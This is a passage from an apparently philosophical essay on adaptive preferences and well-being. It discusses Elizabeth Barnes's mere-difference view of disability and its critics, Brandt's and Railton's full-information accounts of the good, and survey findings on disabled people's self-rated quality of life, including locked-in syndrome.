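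Since the missing option causes this mistake, adaptation is part of the explanation after all. But Eftekhari agrees with Dorsey that many adaptive preferences are unobjectionable, and rejects treating them all as suspect from the start. The account also gives little ground for criticizing Rekha if she never had a view about doctors to revise.

### How much the origin of a preference matters

If everyone's preferences come from their circumstances, we can't dismiss a preference for that reason alone. Otherwise we would have to dismiss the preferences of rich and healthy people too. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has developed this argument in the case of disability. The defenders are right about this, so we can't dismiss the paralysed teacher's satisfaction with his life just because he had to get used to it.

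However, the origin of a preference can still count against it. All beliefs have causes too, but we trust a forecast of dry weather more if it comes from a meteorologist than from a bride planning an outdoor wedding. Barry relies on the same distinction when he criticizes the fox. He calls sour grapes a "highly unreliable method of belief formation", which is an objection to how the belief was formed.

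Preferences are not true or false in the way beliefs are. A liking for enchiladas depends on hardly any beliefs, so its origin hardly matters. But people often prefer one life or job to another because of what they believe each is like, and then it matters whether they were in a position to know. The violinist has done both jobs she is comparing, so she is better placed to know than Rekha, who has never lived near a clinic.

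## The view that disability is a mere difference

Disabled people usually know their own condition better than the people who doubt what they say about it. Some say they are content despite being disabled, and others say they value being disabled and wouldn't want a cure. Elizabeth Barnes argues that we should generally take both groups at their word. Her paper *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) addresses the suspicion that they have merely adapted, as does her book *The Minority Body* (2016), which defends the view that disability is a mere difference. Philosophers still disagree sharply about this. The Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025) contrasts Barnes with Peter Singer, who has held that disabled people's lives are typically worse than other people's.

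### What Barnes denies and what she accepts

In her *Precis of The Minority Body*, Barnes says that disability does not by itself make a person's life better or worse. She rejects what she calls bad-difference views. Some of these hold that disability is bad for a person in itself. Others hold that it tends to make lives worse and would still do so if society changed a great deal. Campbell and Stramondo, reviewing her book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explain that Barnes thinks disability is more like being gay or male.

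Her claim covers only physical disabilities. She counts a person as disabled if their body is in a state for which the disability rights movement is promoting justice. This definition does not include harm, so it leaves open whether disability is harmful.

Barnes accepts that disability can involve real losses. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), she mentions that she has limited mobility and would be at a disadvantage in running or lifting however society treated her. She calls such losses local bads, which make a person's life worse in some respect or for some period, as opposed to global bads, which make it worse overall. A man who longs to be pregnant suffers a local bad because of his sex, but nobody concludes that being male is a misfortune.

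People's attitudes to treatment often follow this distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), most people with achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism, would probably welcome a cure for the narrowing of the spine that can come with it, but many would probably refuse hormones to make them taller.

Barnes also accepts that disabled people are often worse off currently, since they are more likely to be poor, unemployed and isolated. The philosopher John Harris described his opponents as believing that disabled people are not harmed in any way, and Barnes replies that nobody believes this. Barnes's view that disability is a mere difference could still be true even if the paralysed teacher missed climbing for the rest of his life and resented every building without a ramp.

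### Why it isn't enough to call the testimony adaptive

Critics suspect that disabled people who say they are glad to be disabled are like the fox. Barnes's answer runs roughly like this:

1. Many disabled people say that they value being disabled, or that it hasn't made their lives worse.
2. We should believe people about their own lives unless we have a good reason not to.
3. Critics who call these people's preferences adaptive mean either that the preferences formed because other options were closed, or that disability is a worse option which people have learned to accept.
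4. Closed options shape everybody's preferences, including many that we trust.
5. Whether disability is a worse option is the question in dispute, so critics can't assume that it is.
6. Critics therefore need some other evidence before they dismiss what disabled people say.

Suppose a psychiatrist in the 1950s has a gay patient who says he wouldn't want to be straight. The psychiatrist points out that being straight would make the man's life much easier, and concludes that he has talked himself out of wanting a life he can't have. We would now say that the psychiatrist had no evidence for this except his own belief that it is bad to be gay. He could have used the same reasoning to dismiss a woman who was glad to be a woman, since men had more money and freedom.

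Barnes also points out that people who dismissed what gay people said about their lives in the 1950s, or what transgender people said in the 1980s, were often wrong and did a lot of harm. She accepts that disability activists can be wrong, but she thinks we would need very good reasons to conclude that they are systematically mistaken.

Many people have made the opposite mistake of taking women's acceptance of their position as proof that it suited them, which Mill argued was wrong. But a woman can be glad to be a woman without being content with a woman's wages. Nussbaum was worried about Jayamma's attitude to how the brick kiln treated her, whereas the people Barnes has in mind are talking about their bodies. Many of them also campaign against the way society treats disabled people, which makes it less likely that they have simply learned to expect little.

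Barnes grants that disability differs from sexuality in some ways, for instance because disabled people often need medical care and many become disabled as adults. The psychiatrist's mistake shows that his way of arguing is unreliable, but it doesn't show that disability is as harmless as being gay.

Barnes also thinks that people who dismiss this testimony often wrong the speaker. The philosopher Miranda Fricker named this kind of wrong in *Testimonial Injustice* (2007). As McWilliams explains in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, it happens when a hearer gives someone too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. Suppose a patient tells his doctor that he lost sleep, money and friends by having children, but that they made his life better. The doctor believes him. Another patient says much the same about going blind, and the doctor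 writes in her notes that he is in denial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls treating disabled people's reports as especially unreliable a paradigm of epistemic injustice, and says we should judge them by the standards we apply to people who have emigrated, married or had a child. A doctor who doubted both patients equally might be wrong about both, but she would not be committing this injustice.

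Polly Mitchell's *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences* distinguishes preferences that are adaptive in Elster's critical sense from adapted preferences, which have changed as a person got used to a new situation. The teacher's preferences have adapted, since he now likes singing more than climbing, but this alone doesn't make them adaptive in the critical sense.

Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that neither of the usual definitions of adaptive preference (one based on autonomy, the other on well-being) supports a blanket claim that disabled people's judgments of their own lives are distorted. We could still doubt a particular person's judgment. If the teacher said that climbing had always bored him, but his old diaries were full of excitement about it, we would have some evidence of distortion that didn't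 depend on thinking paralysis is bad.

### Whether fewer options make a life worse

Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu, who defend a bad-difference view, offer a reason of the kind Barnes asks for. In a passage she quotes, they say that disability reduces a person's good options, even apart from the effects of prejudice, and therefore tends to make people worse off. They point out that a deaf person can't listen to classical music, while a hearing person can learn sign language.

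Barnes replies that disability can also make new experiences possible, and that philosophers who have never been deaf are badly placed to list them. She also denies that having fewer options generally means having a worse life. Ebenezer Scrooge has far more opportunities than his clerk Bob Cratchit, but we don't assume Scrooge's life is going better.

The Scrooge example is less helpful than it looks. Scrooge is miserable because of his character, so we should compare him not with Cratchit but with a poorer Scrooge, who might well be worse off.

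According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Adrienne Asch and David Wasserman argue that the main goods in life can be reached in many ways, and that most people have more ways than they need. Someone who can't see a sunset can still hear a symphony, and may get as much beauty from life as anyone else. But this depends on how broadly we describe the goods. The blind listener may lack nothing if beauty is what matters, but she does lack something if seeing beautiful things matters separately.

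Jeff McMahan objects that if each disability were neutral, having every disability at once would be neutral too, and that nobody can believe this. He concludes that the bad effects of disabilities largely add up. This doesn't follow if people have several ways to get each good. A town with four bridges may lose one without much trouble, but losing all four cuts it off. The last closure does the most damage, so we can't calculate the harm of losing one bridge by dividing the total harm by four.

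A disability can leave a person with fewer ways to live well, which makes her more vulnerable to losing those that remain. Someone who depends on music for beauty, for example, has more to lose if her hearing fails. She may also need more effort or luck to live as well as someone with more options. This seems a good reason to suspect that many disabilities are somewhat bad for people on average, though it doesn't support the idea that they are tragedies.

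### Whether the view would permit causing disability

Several philosophers, including Singer and McMahan, have argued against the mere-difference view on the grounds that it would permit us to cause disability. We think it is fine to cure blindness but wrong to cause it. If being blind were no worse than being sighted, they say, causing blindness should be permissible too.

Barnes gives three reasons why causing disability can be wrong even if being disabled is neutral. It interferes with someone's life without their consent. It is risky, because they may dislike being disabled. And becoming disabled usually has what she calls transition costs, since a person has to learn new ways of doing things and may lose a career before they have learned them. For similar reasons, it would be wrong to kidnap a Dane and settle him permanently in Portugal, even if people live equally well in both countries.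 In an earlier paper, Barnes (2009) also denied that her view implies that it is permissible to cause disability or withhold treatment for it.

These reasons work well for adults, but an unborn child has no career to lose and no habits to change. Kahane and Savulescu say it would be wrong for a pregnant woman to take thalidomide for morning sickness if she knew it would seriously deform her child's limbs. Barnes agrees, but points out that thalidomide also killed many children, including about 40 percent of those born with visible effects, who died within a year. So the example doesn't isolate what is wrong with causing disability. Singer claims that, on the mere-difference view, pregnant women wouldn't need folic acid. Barnes replies that folic acid also prevents conditions that kill babies.

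This is a fair reply, but an opponent can change the example to a drug that relieves mild nausea, endangers nobody's life and causes the child to be born blind. Barnes can say that taking it would be an unjustified interference and would expose the child to prejudice. But even if society treated blind people perfectly well, many people would think it much worse to take this drug than one that changes the child's sex. Both drugs interfere with the child a great deal, and neither prejudice nor transition costs could explain the difference.

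Barnes suspects that people react like this because they already believe that disability is bad. If so, their reaction is not further evidence for the belief. Kahane and Savulescu answer that philosophers test theories against such reactions all the time. Critics of utilitarianism, for instance, object that it might require us to torture an innocent person, without first looking for a premise that utilitarians accept. Barnes grants that this is a normal way to argue but thinks it is unsafe here because majorities have so often been wrong about the lives of minorities.

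Kahane and Savulescu also think their explanation is simpler. They can say that causing disability is wrong in all these cases because disability is bad for people, while Barnes needs different reasons in different cases. She replies that she expects this, because people can cause disability in many different ways.

The reaction to the nausea drug seems to be some evidence against her view, but it would be stronger evidence if people had a better record of judging what disabled lives are like.

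Barnes objects to treating cures as the dream of every disabled person, but she does not oppose research into them. Some disabled people want to stop being disabled, and she expects some would want this even in a more just society.

### Whether any single relation holds

Campbell and Stramondo (2017), in *The Complicated Relationship of Disability and Well-Being*, agree that most disabilities are neutral in the sense that they are neither good nor bad in themselves. But they think we can't make simple generalizations about whether disabilities leave people better or worse off. A disability usually affects what work a person does, how they spend their time and how others treat them. These effects may be mostly good for one person and mostly bad for another with the same diagnosis.

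Barnes similarly thinks that the effect of a disability depends on what it is combined with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the two sides are closer than they sound, and that calling disability neutral in itself may be a very weak claim. Unemployment may not be bad in itself either, apart from the poverty, boredom and everything else it leads to, but most people would still rather avoid it.

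Crawley (2022), in *What is the Bad-Difference View of Disability?*, argues that Barnes's opponents should claim only that a person is likely to be worse off, all things considered, with a disability than without one. This claim allows the effects of a disability to vary widely from person to person. Suppose a disability would lower the well-being of 60 percent of people by 1 point and raise that of the other 40 percent by 2 points. Crawley's claim would be true of this disability because most people would be worse off, even though the average effect would be a gain of 0.2 points (0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1).

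If Crawley's claim is about a society without prejudice against disabled people, Barnes has to reject it, while Campbell and Stramondo could accept it but deny that it matters much. The question seems hard to settle because nobody has lived in such a society. Surveys of disabled people today find somewhat lower average well-being, but they don't directly show how much of the gap would remain without prejudice. Such a society could also take many forms, and a disability might be harmful in only some of them.

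### People who wish they were not disabled, and people who cannot say

In *The Minority Body*, Barnes acknowledges that some people see their disability as a tragedy and wish they didn't have it. She can believe them because she holds only that disability isn't bad by itself. Her supporters would repeat the psychiatrist's mistake in reverse if they said that such people have absorbed society's prejudices. Stramondo's argument applies to disability bioethicists as well as to their opponents. Anyone who wants to discount a wish for a cure needs evidence other than the belief that disability is harmless.

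We also risk hearing more from some disabled people than from others, because people who are in severe pain or shut away in an institution are less likely to write a book about their experience.

Some people can't describe how their lives are going. A woman with a profound intellectual disability, for example, might not speak or understand the question. Her carers might see that she loves music and is delighted when her brother visits. This would be good evidence that she enjoys her life, but little evidence of whether she would be better off without her disability. Barnes's argument starts from what people say, so it can't be extended to her, and Barnes leaves open whether intellectual disability is harmful. James Gould's *The Complicated but Plain Relationship of Intellectual Disability and Well-being* (2020) questions whether Campbell and Stramondo's view holds for intellectual disability,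 and Gould has defended the view that intellectual disability is harmful.

### Disability and basic capabilities

A list of basic capabilities may conflict with the mere-difference view. Early versions of Nussbaum's list included the use of all five senses, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. She later changed this to being able to use the senses, which a blind person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a life can go very well without one of the capabilities she considers essential, and that there is no clear way to decide which capabilities belong in a minimum set.

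Jessica Begon's *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) avoids much of the conflict by distinguishing what is good for people from what society owes them. A wheelchair user who never goes out may be right that he is happy at home, but the council still can't use his happiness as a reason not to install lifts in the railway station.

Begon (2023), in *Disability Through the Lens of Justice*, defines disability as being unable to exercise the control over one's life that everyone should have. She thinks justice requires giving people this control, and that they needn't become physically normal to have it. The lifts would be enough if they let the man travel when he wants to. Purinton (2025), reviewing the book, says it aims to guide how liberal democratic states treat disabled people in public policy.

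Begon and Barnes define disability differently. Begon's definition makes it always a disadvantage, whereas Barnes calls it neutral. After the council put in the lifts, the wheelchair user would still be disabled on Barnes's definition but might not be on Begon's. Begon and Barnes could both say that his body is not the problem and that he should have had the lifts. A real conflict arises only if someone claims that walking itself belongs on the list of capabilities, or that anyone who lacks a capability on the list must have a worse life.

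### What testimony can establish

Testimony is good evidence that a disabled person's life is going well. The writer Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and needed an assistant to reposition her every 20 minutes, described running a therapy practice, making art, travelling, and taking her blender out to dinner so that she could eat lobster with friends. Even someone who distrusts reports of happiness can recognize a full life in this. Such testimony is enough to answer anyone who thinks severe disability makes life not worth living, or who would refuse life-saving treatment to a disabled newborn on that ground.

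It is hard to know from testimony whether a person is as well off as they would have been without the disability. A teacher disabled in a car crash twenty years ago can compare his life before and after it, but he can't observe the life he would have had without the crash. Someone blind from birth has no earlier life with sight to compare. These people may still be better judges than outsiders, who have no first-hand experience of their lives. Their judgment matters most when they are deciding about their own treatment, and they don't need to prove it correct to refuse an operation.

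Barnes's mere-difference view requires more than this, because it is about disability in general and about societies fairer than ours. Some disabled people say that disability made their lives better, and others say it made them worse. We would expect this if disability were neutral and its effects depended on everything else in a person's life, but also if disability were usually somewhat bad and brought some people enough good to make up for the bad.

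Kazez (2016) discusses a letter to the *New York Times* from Erin Hawley, who wrote that she wouldn't want her disability taken away, despite pain, anxiety and breathing problems. Barnes would count these as local bads. As another explanation of Hawley's preference, Kazez suggests that bad things can become so much a part of someone's life story that they can't wish them away without wishing to be someone else. If so, Hawley's wish to stay as she is may be sincere, well informed and reasonable even if her disability has been bad for her. A critic of the mere-difference view can therefore accept her preference without calling it adaptive.

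## The view that a fully informed self should decide

If Kazez is right about Erin Hawley, a person can know her own life well and still want something that isn't best for her. On full-information accounts of well-being, a person's good is what she would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well, so this could not happen to someone who knew enough and reasoned well. Loeb (1995) writes in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that, however thirsty he was, he would stop wanting to drink from a glass if he learned that it held poison. The later desire seems better than the earlier one because he knows more.

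Such an account could be very useful for assessing adaptive preferences. It might show that the labourer is wrong to be content without a clinic, and the standard would be what she herself would want if fully informed, instead of a philosopher's list of goods.

Harsanyi's chapter in Sen and Williams's collection distinguishes manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are those people show in their behaviour, including any based on factual errors, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind "most conducive to rational choice". Harsanyi wants social policy to satisfy true preferences. He thinks the claim that someone wants what is bad for him makes sense only if, at some deeper level, that person's own preferences conflict with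 what he is trying to get.

Harsanyi doesn't describe the state of mind a person needs to choose well, and Nussbaum thinks a lot depends on it. Vasanti, who feared both her husband and what would happen if she left him, was surely not in it. But if it requires freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, Harsanyi has added ideals that go well beyond correcting people's mistakes. Full information might also fail to change a sadist's preferences. Harsanyi excludes antisocial preferences because he holds that morality rests on goodwill, so the hostile part of a personality has no claim to be considered.

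### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt gave a more exact account in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls a desire rational if it would survive, or arise from, a process he names cognitive psychotherapy. Nobody has to go through the process, since the question is what would happen if they did. It works roughly as follows:

1. The person gathers the facts that would affect a particular desire. According to Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, these can come from the science of the person's day or from other publicly accessible evidence, and the person may also use the principles of logic.
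2. She pictures each fact to herself vividly and repeatedly.
3. Nothing else may influence her. Brandt rules out the prestige of other people, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially produced feelings such as relaxation.
4. If the desire is still there, it has survived and is rational. If it can't persist alongside clear and repeated judgments about the facts, it is irrational.

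The repetition matters because Brandt thinks many errors are too deeply rooted for a single correction to remove. A man who is afraid of flying may know the accident statistics well and still want to take the train. Brandt would have him review the statistics many times, in detail, before deciding whether his preference for trains is rational.

A desire can survive Brandt's process even if it was formed in a questionable way. Brandt asks whether the fear of flying would persist, whereas Elster would ask how it began.

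### Four kinds of mistaken desire

Brandt expected the process to remove four kinds of desire. The simplest depend on false beliefs, such as wanting to drink from Loeb's glass. Others come from generalizing from untypical examples. Someone who avoids all dogs because a vicious one bit him might stop if he thought about enough ordinary dogs.

Brandt also distrusts attitudes that a culture passes on without any experience of the thing itself. His examples are aversions to collecting garbage and to marrying someone of another race, religion or nationality. He thinks people who tried these things might find them very satisfying, and he sees no reason anyone would dislike them in themselves without having been taught to. He grants that a couple's neighbours may disapprove, but he thinks that caring intensely about this rests on a false belief that other people's attitudes are crucially important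 to an adult.

The fourth kind consists of desires that early deprivation has exaggerated. Brandt takes his example from a woman's letter to the advice column Dear Abby. Her husband, who grew up fatherless during the Depression, was now wealthy but still obsessed with saving for his old age. He bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread, and his family was unhappy. Brandt compares him to laboratory rats that hoard food after a period of hunger, and claims that such a desire would weaken if the man became conscious of its causes.

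Suppose the man has $3 million and spends $30,000 a year, so his money would last a century even without interest. If he pictured this clearly every day and came to want new clothes, his present desire to save would be irrational by Brandt's test.

The saver's preference is adaptive in that he has it because of what was once available to him. Unlike the fox, he responded to scarcity by wanting something more, and he kept wanting it after the scarcity ended. He is a good case for Brandt because his behaviour so plainly conflicts with the facts about his present wealth.

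### Two foxes and a brick-kiln worker

The process works well on a fox who wrongly believes the grapes are sour. He pictures how sweet they are, and since he likes sweet things, he wants them again.

Holton's other fox knows that the grapes are sweet and no longer wants them. If he pictures their taste every morning for a month, his appetite may come back, as reading a menu can make people hungry. Brandt could then call his indifference irrational. But if his appetite doesn't come back, Brandt has to call the indifference rational, even though the fox lost interest only because he couldn't jump high enough. Telling the fox about this cause may not change anything, since he may already know it and not mind.

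A fully informed fox would also know that the grapes are out of reach. If he vividly pictured his failed jumps, he might lose whatever appetite he had left. The process would then complete the adaptation it was supposed to test. Brandt could tell the fox to think only about the taste, but he would need a reason for leaving out the fact that the grapes are out of reach.

Jayamma already knows that the men at the kiln earn more. She might learn that women elsewhere earn as much as men, and thinking about what she could buy with the extra money might make her want it more. But nobody could tell her during the process that her pay is unfair, because Brandt bars evaluative language. The facts might therefore strengthen her wish for a higher wage without giving her the idea that her employer is wronging her.

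Other facts could make her more resigned. She might really lose the job if she protested. The economist Gary Becker argued that when employers and teachers believe women or minorities are less productive, members of these groups invest less in their own education and training, which makes the belief true. A girl in that position who understands her job prospects may find good reason to leave school.

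So the process corrects ignorance better than it corrects acceptance of an unfair arrangement. It would probably have helped the villagers in Andhra Pradesh, who did not know they were malnourished. Many cases in the literature on deprivation are partly like theirs, and information alone could do a lot of good.

### Whether the process is free of values

Brandt describes cognitive psychotherapy as "value-free reflection". Nussbaum argues that he gets the conclusions he wants only by relying on values. She says that excluding authority and intimidation from the process expresses a belief in independence and liberty, though she thinks these are good values to include.

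Nussbaum finds the category of culturally transmitted attitudes more troubling. An untaught child might not disdain garbage collectors, but might also feel no aversion to cruelty and no passion for justice or free speech. If the process removes every attitude people learn only from their culture, it removes that aversion and that passion too. Whether other people's attitudes matter also depends on what a person cares about, so someone who thinks her parents' approval is important hasn't made a factual error. Nussbaum also says we can't call the saver's desire "exaggerated" without already having some idea of how much a person should care about money.

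Brandt's best reply is probably that the four kinds of mistake are predictions about the process, not part of it. He doesn't need to know how much saving is proper to call the man's desire exaggerated. He can say it is exaggerated by however much it would shrink if the man faced the facts. He can defend barring some influences in a similar way. A researcher testing a blood-pressure drug keeps the patients off other drugs to see what this one does, without implying that the others are bad.

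This answers a good part of Nussbaum's criticism, but Brandt must then accept whatever the process produces. The saver might picture his bank balance a thousand times and still prefer stale bread. A woman who loves her parents might still refuse to marry a man whose religion they dislike. Brandt would have to call both rational, and he could no longer promise that the process would leave people as independent and unprejudiced as he hoped. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a related criticism of his moral theory, arguing that people would choose the utilitarian society he favours mainly because they were already benevolent, not because they had been through cognitive psychotherapy.

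The reply also leaves open why surviving this process should make a desire worth satisfying. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* distinguishes the view that a desire is rational because it survives from the view that it survives because it was already rational. Brandt's reply needs the first view, since the second requires some other standard of rationality. But on the first view, the design of the process matters a great deal, because there is no independent standard for checking its results.

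The saver's case shows how much the design can matter. On Velleman's description, he must represent every fact that would affect his desire, including how hungry he was as a boy. If he pictures the hunger more vividly than the bank balance, he may want to save even more. Brandt could tell him to picture both equally vividly, but it is not obvious what equal vividness means for a memory and a number. A table, a film and a neighbour's story might convey the same facts but affect what he wants quite differently.

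Loeb objects that relying only on the science of the day makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. Psychiatrists in the 1950s classified homosexuality as a mental disorder, so a gay patient at that time might have had to rehearse a diagnosis that later psychiatrists rejected.

Repeated exposure might also destroy harmless likings. Suppose a man enjoys the smell of pipe tobacco because his grandfather smoked a pipe. If he reminded himself every day that the smell comes only from burning leaves, he might stop enjoying it, but it is hard to see how this would make him more rational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* suggests that Brandt's method really distinguishes psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. It could be worth knowing whether the saver's desire is healthy, but that wouldn't show that the desire is aimed at something good.

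### Asking an adviser

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) avoids some of these problems by treating the fully informed self as an adviser. Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons without error and has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

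Lonnie-Plus says what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, not what he wants for himself. This matters because their needs differ. Lonnie-Plus has nothing left to learn, for example, but he might still want Lonnie to learn more about dehydration. Railton adds that the facts about Lonnie and his situation make the fluids good for him, and that the adviser's opinion only reflects those facts.

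Railton admits that an adviser might sometimes recommend repulsive things, because some people may be the kind who need them to flourish. He would rather call these things immoral or ugly than insist that they could never be good for anyone.

If Jayamma had such an adviser, the advice would depend heavily on what she could change. An adviser who knew that the kiln would never raise her pay might want her not to dwell on it. The narrator of a Rabindranath Tagore story that Nussbaum quotes reasons similarly, saying that a woman who cannot change the rules governing her life suffers pointlessly if she feels their injustice. The adviser could still want Jayamma to take equal pay if anyone offered it. So Railton can say both that she is sensible not to hope for better pay and that better pay would be good for her, which seems a considerable advantage over Brandt.

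However, the adviser must also want Jayamma to have only desires that she could reasonably come to have. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this limits the advice to what the informed self could reliably convey to the actual person. If the adviser had learned something about equality that Jayamma could not grasp in her circumstances, the adviser could not reasonably want her to act on it.

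### Whether one adviser can compare different lives

Connie Rosati questions whether people should care what such an adviser thinks. *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) considers choices that would turn us into different people, such as between a religious life and a secular one. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains that for Rosati a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser needs empathy to understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends. But if the woman has no empathy, she may not care about the adviser's concern for her friends.

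If Rosati is right, the people who have adapted most completely have the least reason to listen to their advisers. Jayamma's adviser might be indignant about the kiln, but Jayamma might see this as a stranger's attitude. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals help motivate her, so an adviser can take account of the kind of person she hopes to be. This helps if Jayamma has an ideal that conflicts with her acceptance, though her ideals may have adapted too. Sarch (2010) rejects the assumption that something can benefit a person only if she can care about it, and argues that Rosati's arguments for it all fail.

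Rosati also doubts that a single adviser could understand all the lives a person might lead. A person can taste two flavours of ice cream and compare them without changing much. But to appreciate a life of sympathy fully, a normal person has to be sympathetic, and appreciating a life of determined insensitivity requires a different character. An adviser who could appreciate both might lack the settled character needed to prefer either. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

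Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, likewise concludes that the approach is unworkable. The forum post *Against utilitarianism*, by the pseudonymous writer gwern, sets out Sobel's argument as a series of options. An adviser who only reads about a life may miss what living it would reveal. If he instead lives several lives in turn, he brings knowledge from the earlier ones into the later ones. An adviser who had already been a gardener, for instance, couldn't experience a sheltered monk's life as the monk does, because the monk has no idea what a gardener's life is like. Forgetting each life before starting the next would avoid this problem, but the adviser may then judge the lives differently depending on which one he is living, and something has to settle which judgment counts.

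Sobel's point also applies to the limitations that the theory removes, which he says help to shape "our capacity to value in the ways that we do" (quoted in Murphy 1999). The monk may love his routine partly because he has known nothing else. An adviser who has known other lives might not find out what the monk's own life is worth to him.

Gwern's post collects several replies from defenders. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis, argued that a ranking of lives, like our ordinary comparisons, can be accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa, in another 2006 thesis, thought an adviser could judge a life well without taking up its point of view. Gwern also rejects the assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake, since no moral theory could meet that standard. These replies seem enough to save many comparisons. An adviser doesn't need to live as Lonnie to know that milk will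 make him ill, or as the labourer to know that an untreated infection could kill her. The replies are less convincing about the monk, where the question is how much his contentment is worth.

Another option is to require the adviser to have less information. Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account based on what a person is capable of knowing as she is. This adviser would be much more like the actual person, who would have more reason to listen to her. But the adviser would also share more of the person's adaptation. If Jayamma's upbringing has made it hard for her to imagine being equal to the men at the kiln, her adviser will find it hard too.

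### What a stronger filter would need

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks desires make things good should correct those desires at all. We keep a watch's batteries charged because we want it to show the right time, and the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to charge it.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would make her unhappy. She wants the marriage as she imagines it, and information would let her respond to the marriage she would actually get. This is a good reason to correct desires with facts, even for someone who thinks there is no further truth about what is good for her. But it only supports telling people what their options are like, not changing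 what they care about once they know.

Full information therefore leaves the deepest adaptations in place. It corrects the fox who thinks the grapes are sour, but it may not change the other fox's indifference or Jayamma's view that unequal pay is just how things are. Anyone who wants to exclude these has to require more than information, for example that the person be unafraid and think herself as important as anyone else. Jayamma might well object to her wages under those conditions. But a religious conservative could require humility and respect for tradition instead, and Jayamma would then probably accept her wages more firmly than before. To choose between these requirements, we need a view about which attitudes are worth having, which we can't get from facts about the kiln. Designers of AI systems meant to follow people's idealized values would need such a view too.

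Nussbaum openly accepts this. When she checks her list against informed desire, she asks what people would want if they had been free of intimidation and contempt. Defenders of the factual filter can instead accept that Jayamma's preference may survive it, and object that her wages are unjust, as Barry would. They would then have to admit that, by their own account of what is good for her, the kiln owner's unjust treatment might not make her life worse.

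## Who is mistaken when disabled people rate their lives higher than outsiders expect

Nobody has all the knowledge that a full-information account requires, but many disabled people know life with a disability from experience, and they often describe it more favourably than outsiders who have to imagine it. This pattern became widely known as the disability paradox after Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 percent said their quality of life was good or excellent, although most observers would have thought their daily lives undesirable.

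This figure supports only a limited conclusion, because nearly half of these people did not call their quality of life good, and we can't tell from it how similar people without disabilities would have answered. The Dish's *Disabled But Not Despairing* (2014) quotes the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who says surveys consistently find that disabled people rate their quality of life as highly as other people do, or even higher. That claim is much stronger than the claim that they rate it higher than outsiders expect, and the evidence for it is much weaker. Ratings that exceed outsiders' expectations are a paradox only if those expectations were reasonable, and Koch (2000) rejects the label in *The illusion of paradox*.

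The outsiders include people who work with patients every day. The Independent Living Institute cites a 1990 study in which people in rehabilitation after spinal cord injuries rated themselves about as depressed as the general population. Hospital staff consistently thought the patients were more depressed than they said.

### Accident victims and people with locked-in syndrome

Writers often cite a 1978 study by the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman as evidence that people get over almost anything. The psychologists interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents within the past year, and a comparison group of 22. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00, the comparison group at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

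Oswald and Powdthavee (2007) point out in *Does Happiness Adapt?* that these results don't support the usual story. The paralysed people were less happy than the comparison group, and the difference was statistically significant. The winners were slightly happier. That difference was not significant, but a real one could easily go undetected in groups this small. Still, the accident victims rated themselves above the middle of the scale, which is probably higher than most readers would expect so soon after such an injury.

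Locked-in syndrome is a more extreme case. Damage to the brainstem, usually from a stroke, leaves people fully conscious but unable to speak or move their limbs, and many can communicate only with their eyes. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* reports a survey in which 35.8 percent of healthy people said they would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were in this condition. Another 38.9 percent were unsure.

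Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011), in *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being, and 65 gave answers complete enough to use. The scale ran from −5, the worst period of the person's life, to +5, the best period before the syndrome. Forty-seven people (72 percent) chose 0 or above, with a median rating of +3. The other 18 had a median of −4.

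Miserable people may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire. Bruno and colleagues accept that the results are probably too favourable, since the patients who left out the ratings had more pain, and all of them needed a helper to send their answers. But even if all the other 103 members were unhappy, 47 out of 168, or 28 percent, were happy. This refutes the view that nobody could be happy in this condition, though a doctor couldn't honestly tell a new patient that she has a 72 percent chance of happiness.

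People who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were more often happy. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues questioned 39 patients twice, six years apart, for *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015). According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75 percent reported that their quality of life was stable or had improved, and how disabled they were at the start did not predict their quality of life at the end. This makes it less likely that early deaths fully explain why longer-term patients were more often happy, but the study included only patients who survived to answer the second time.

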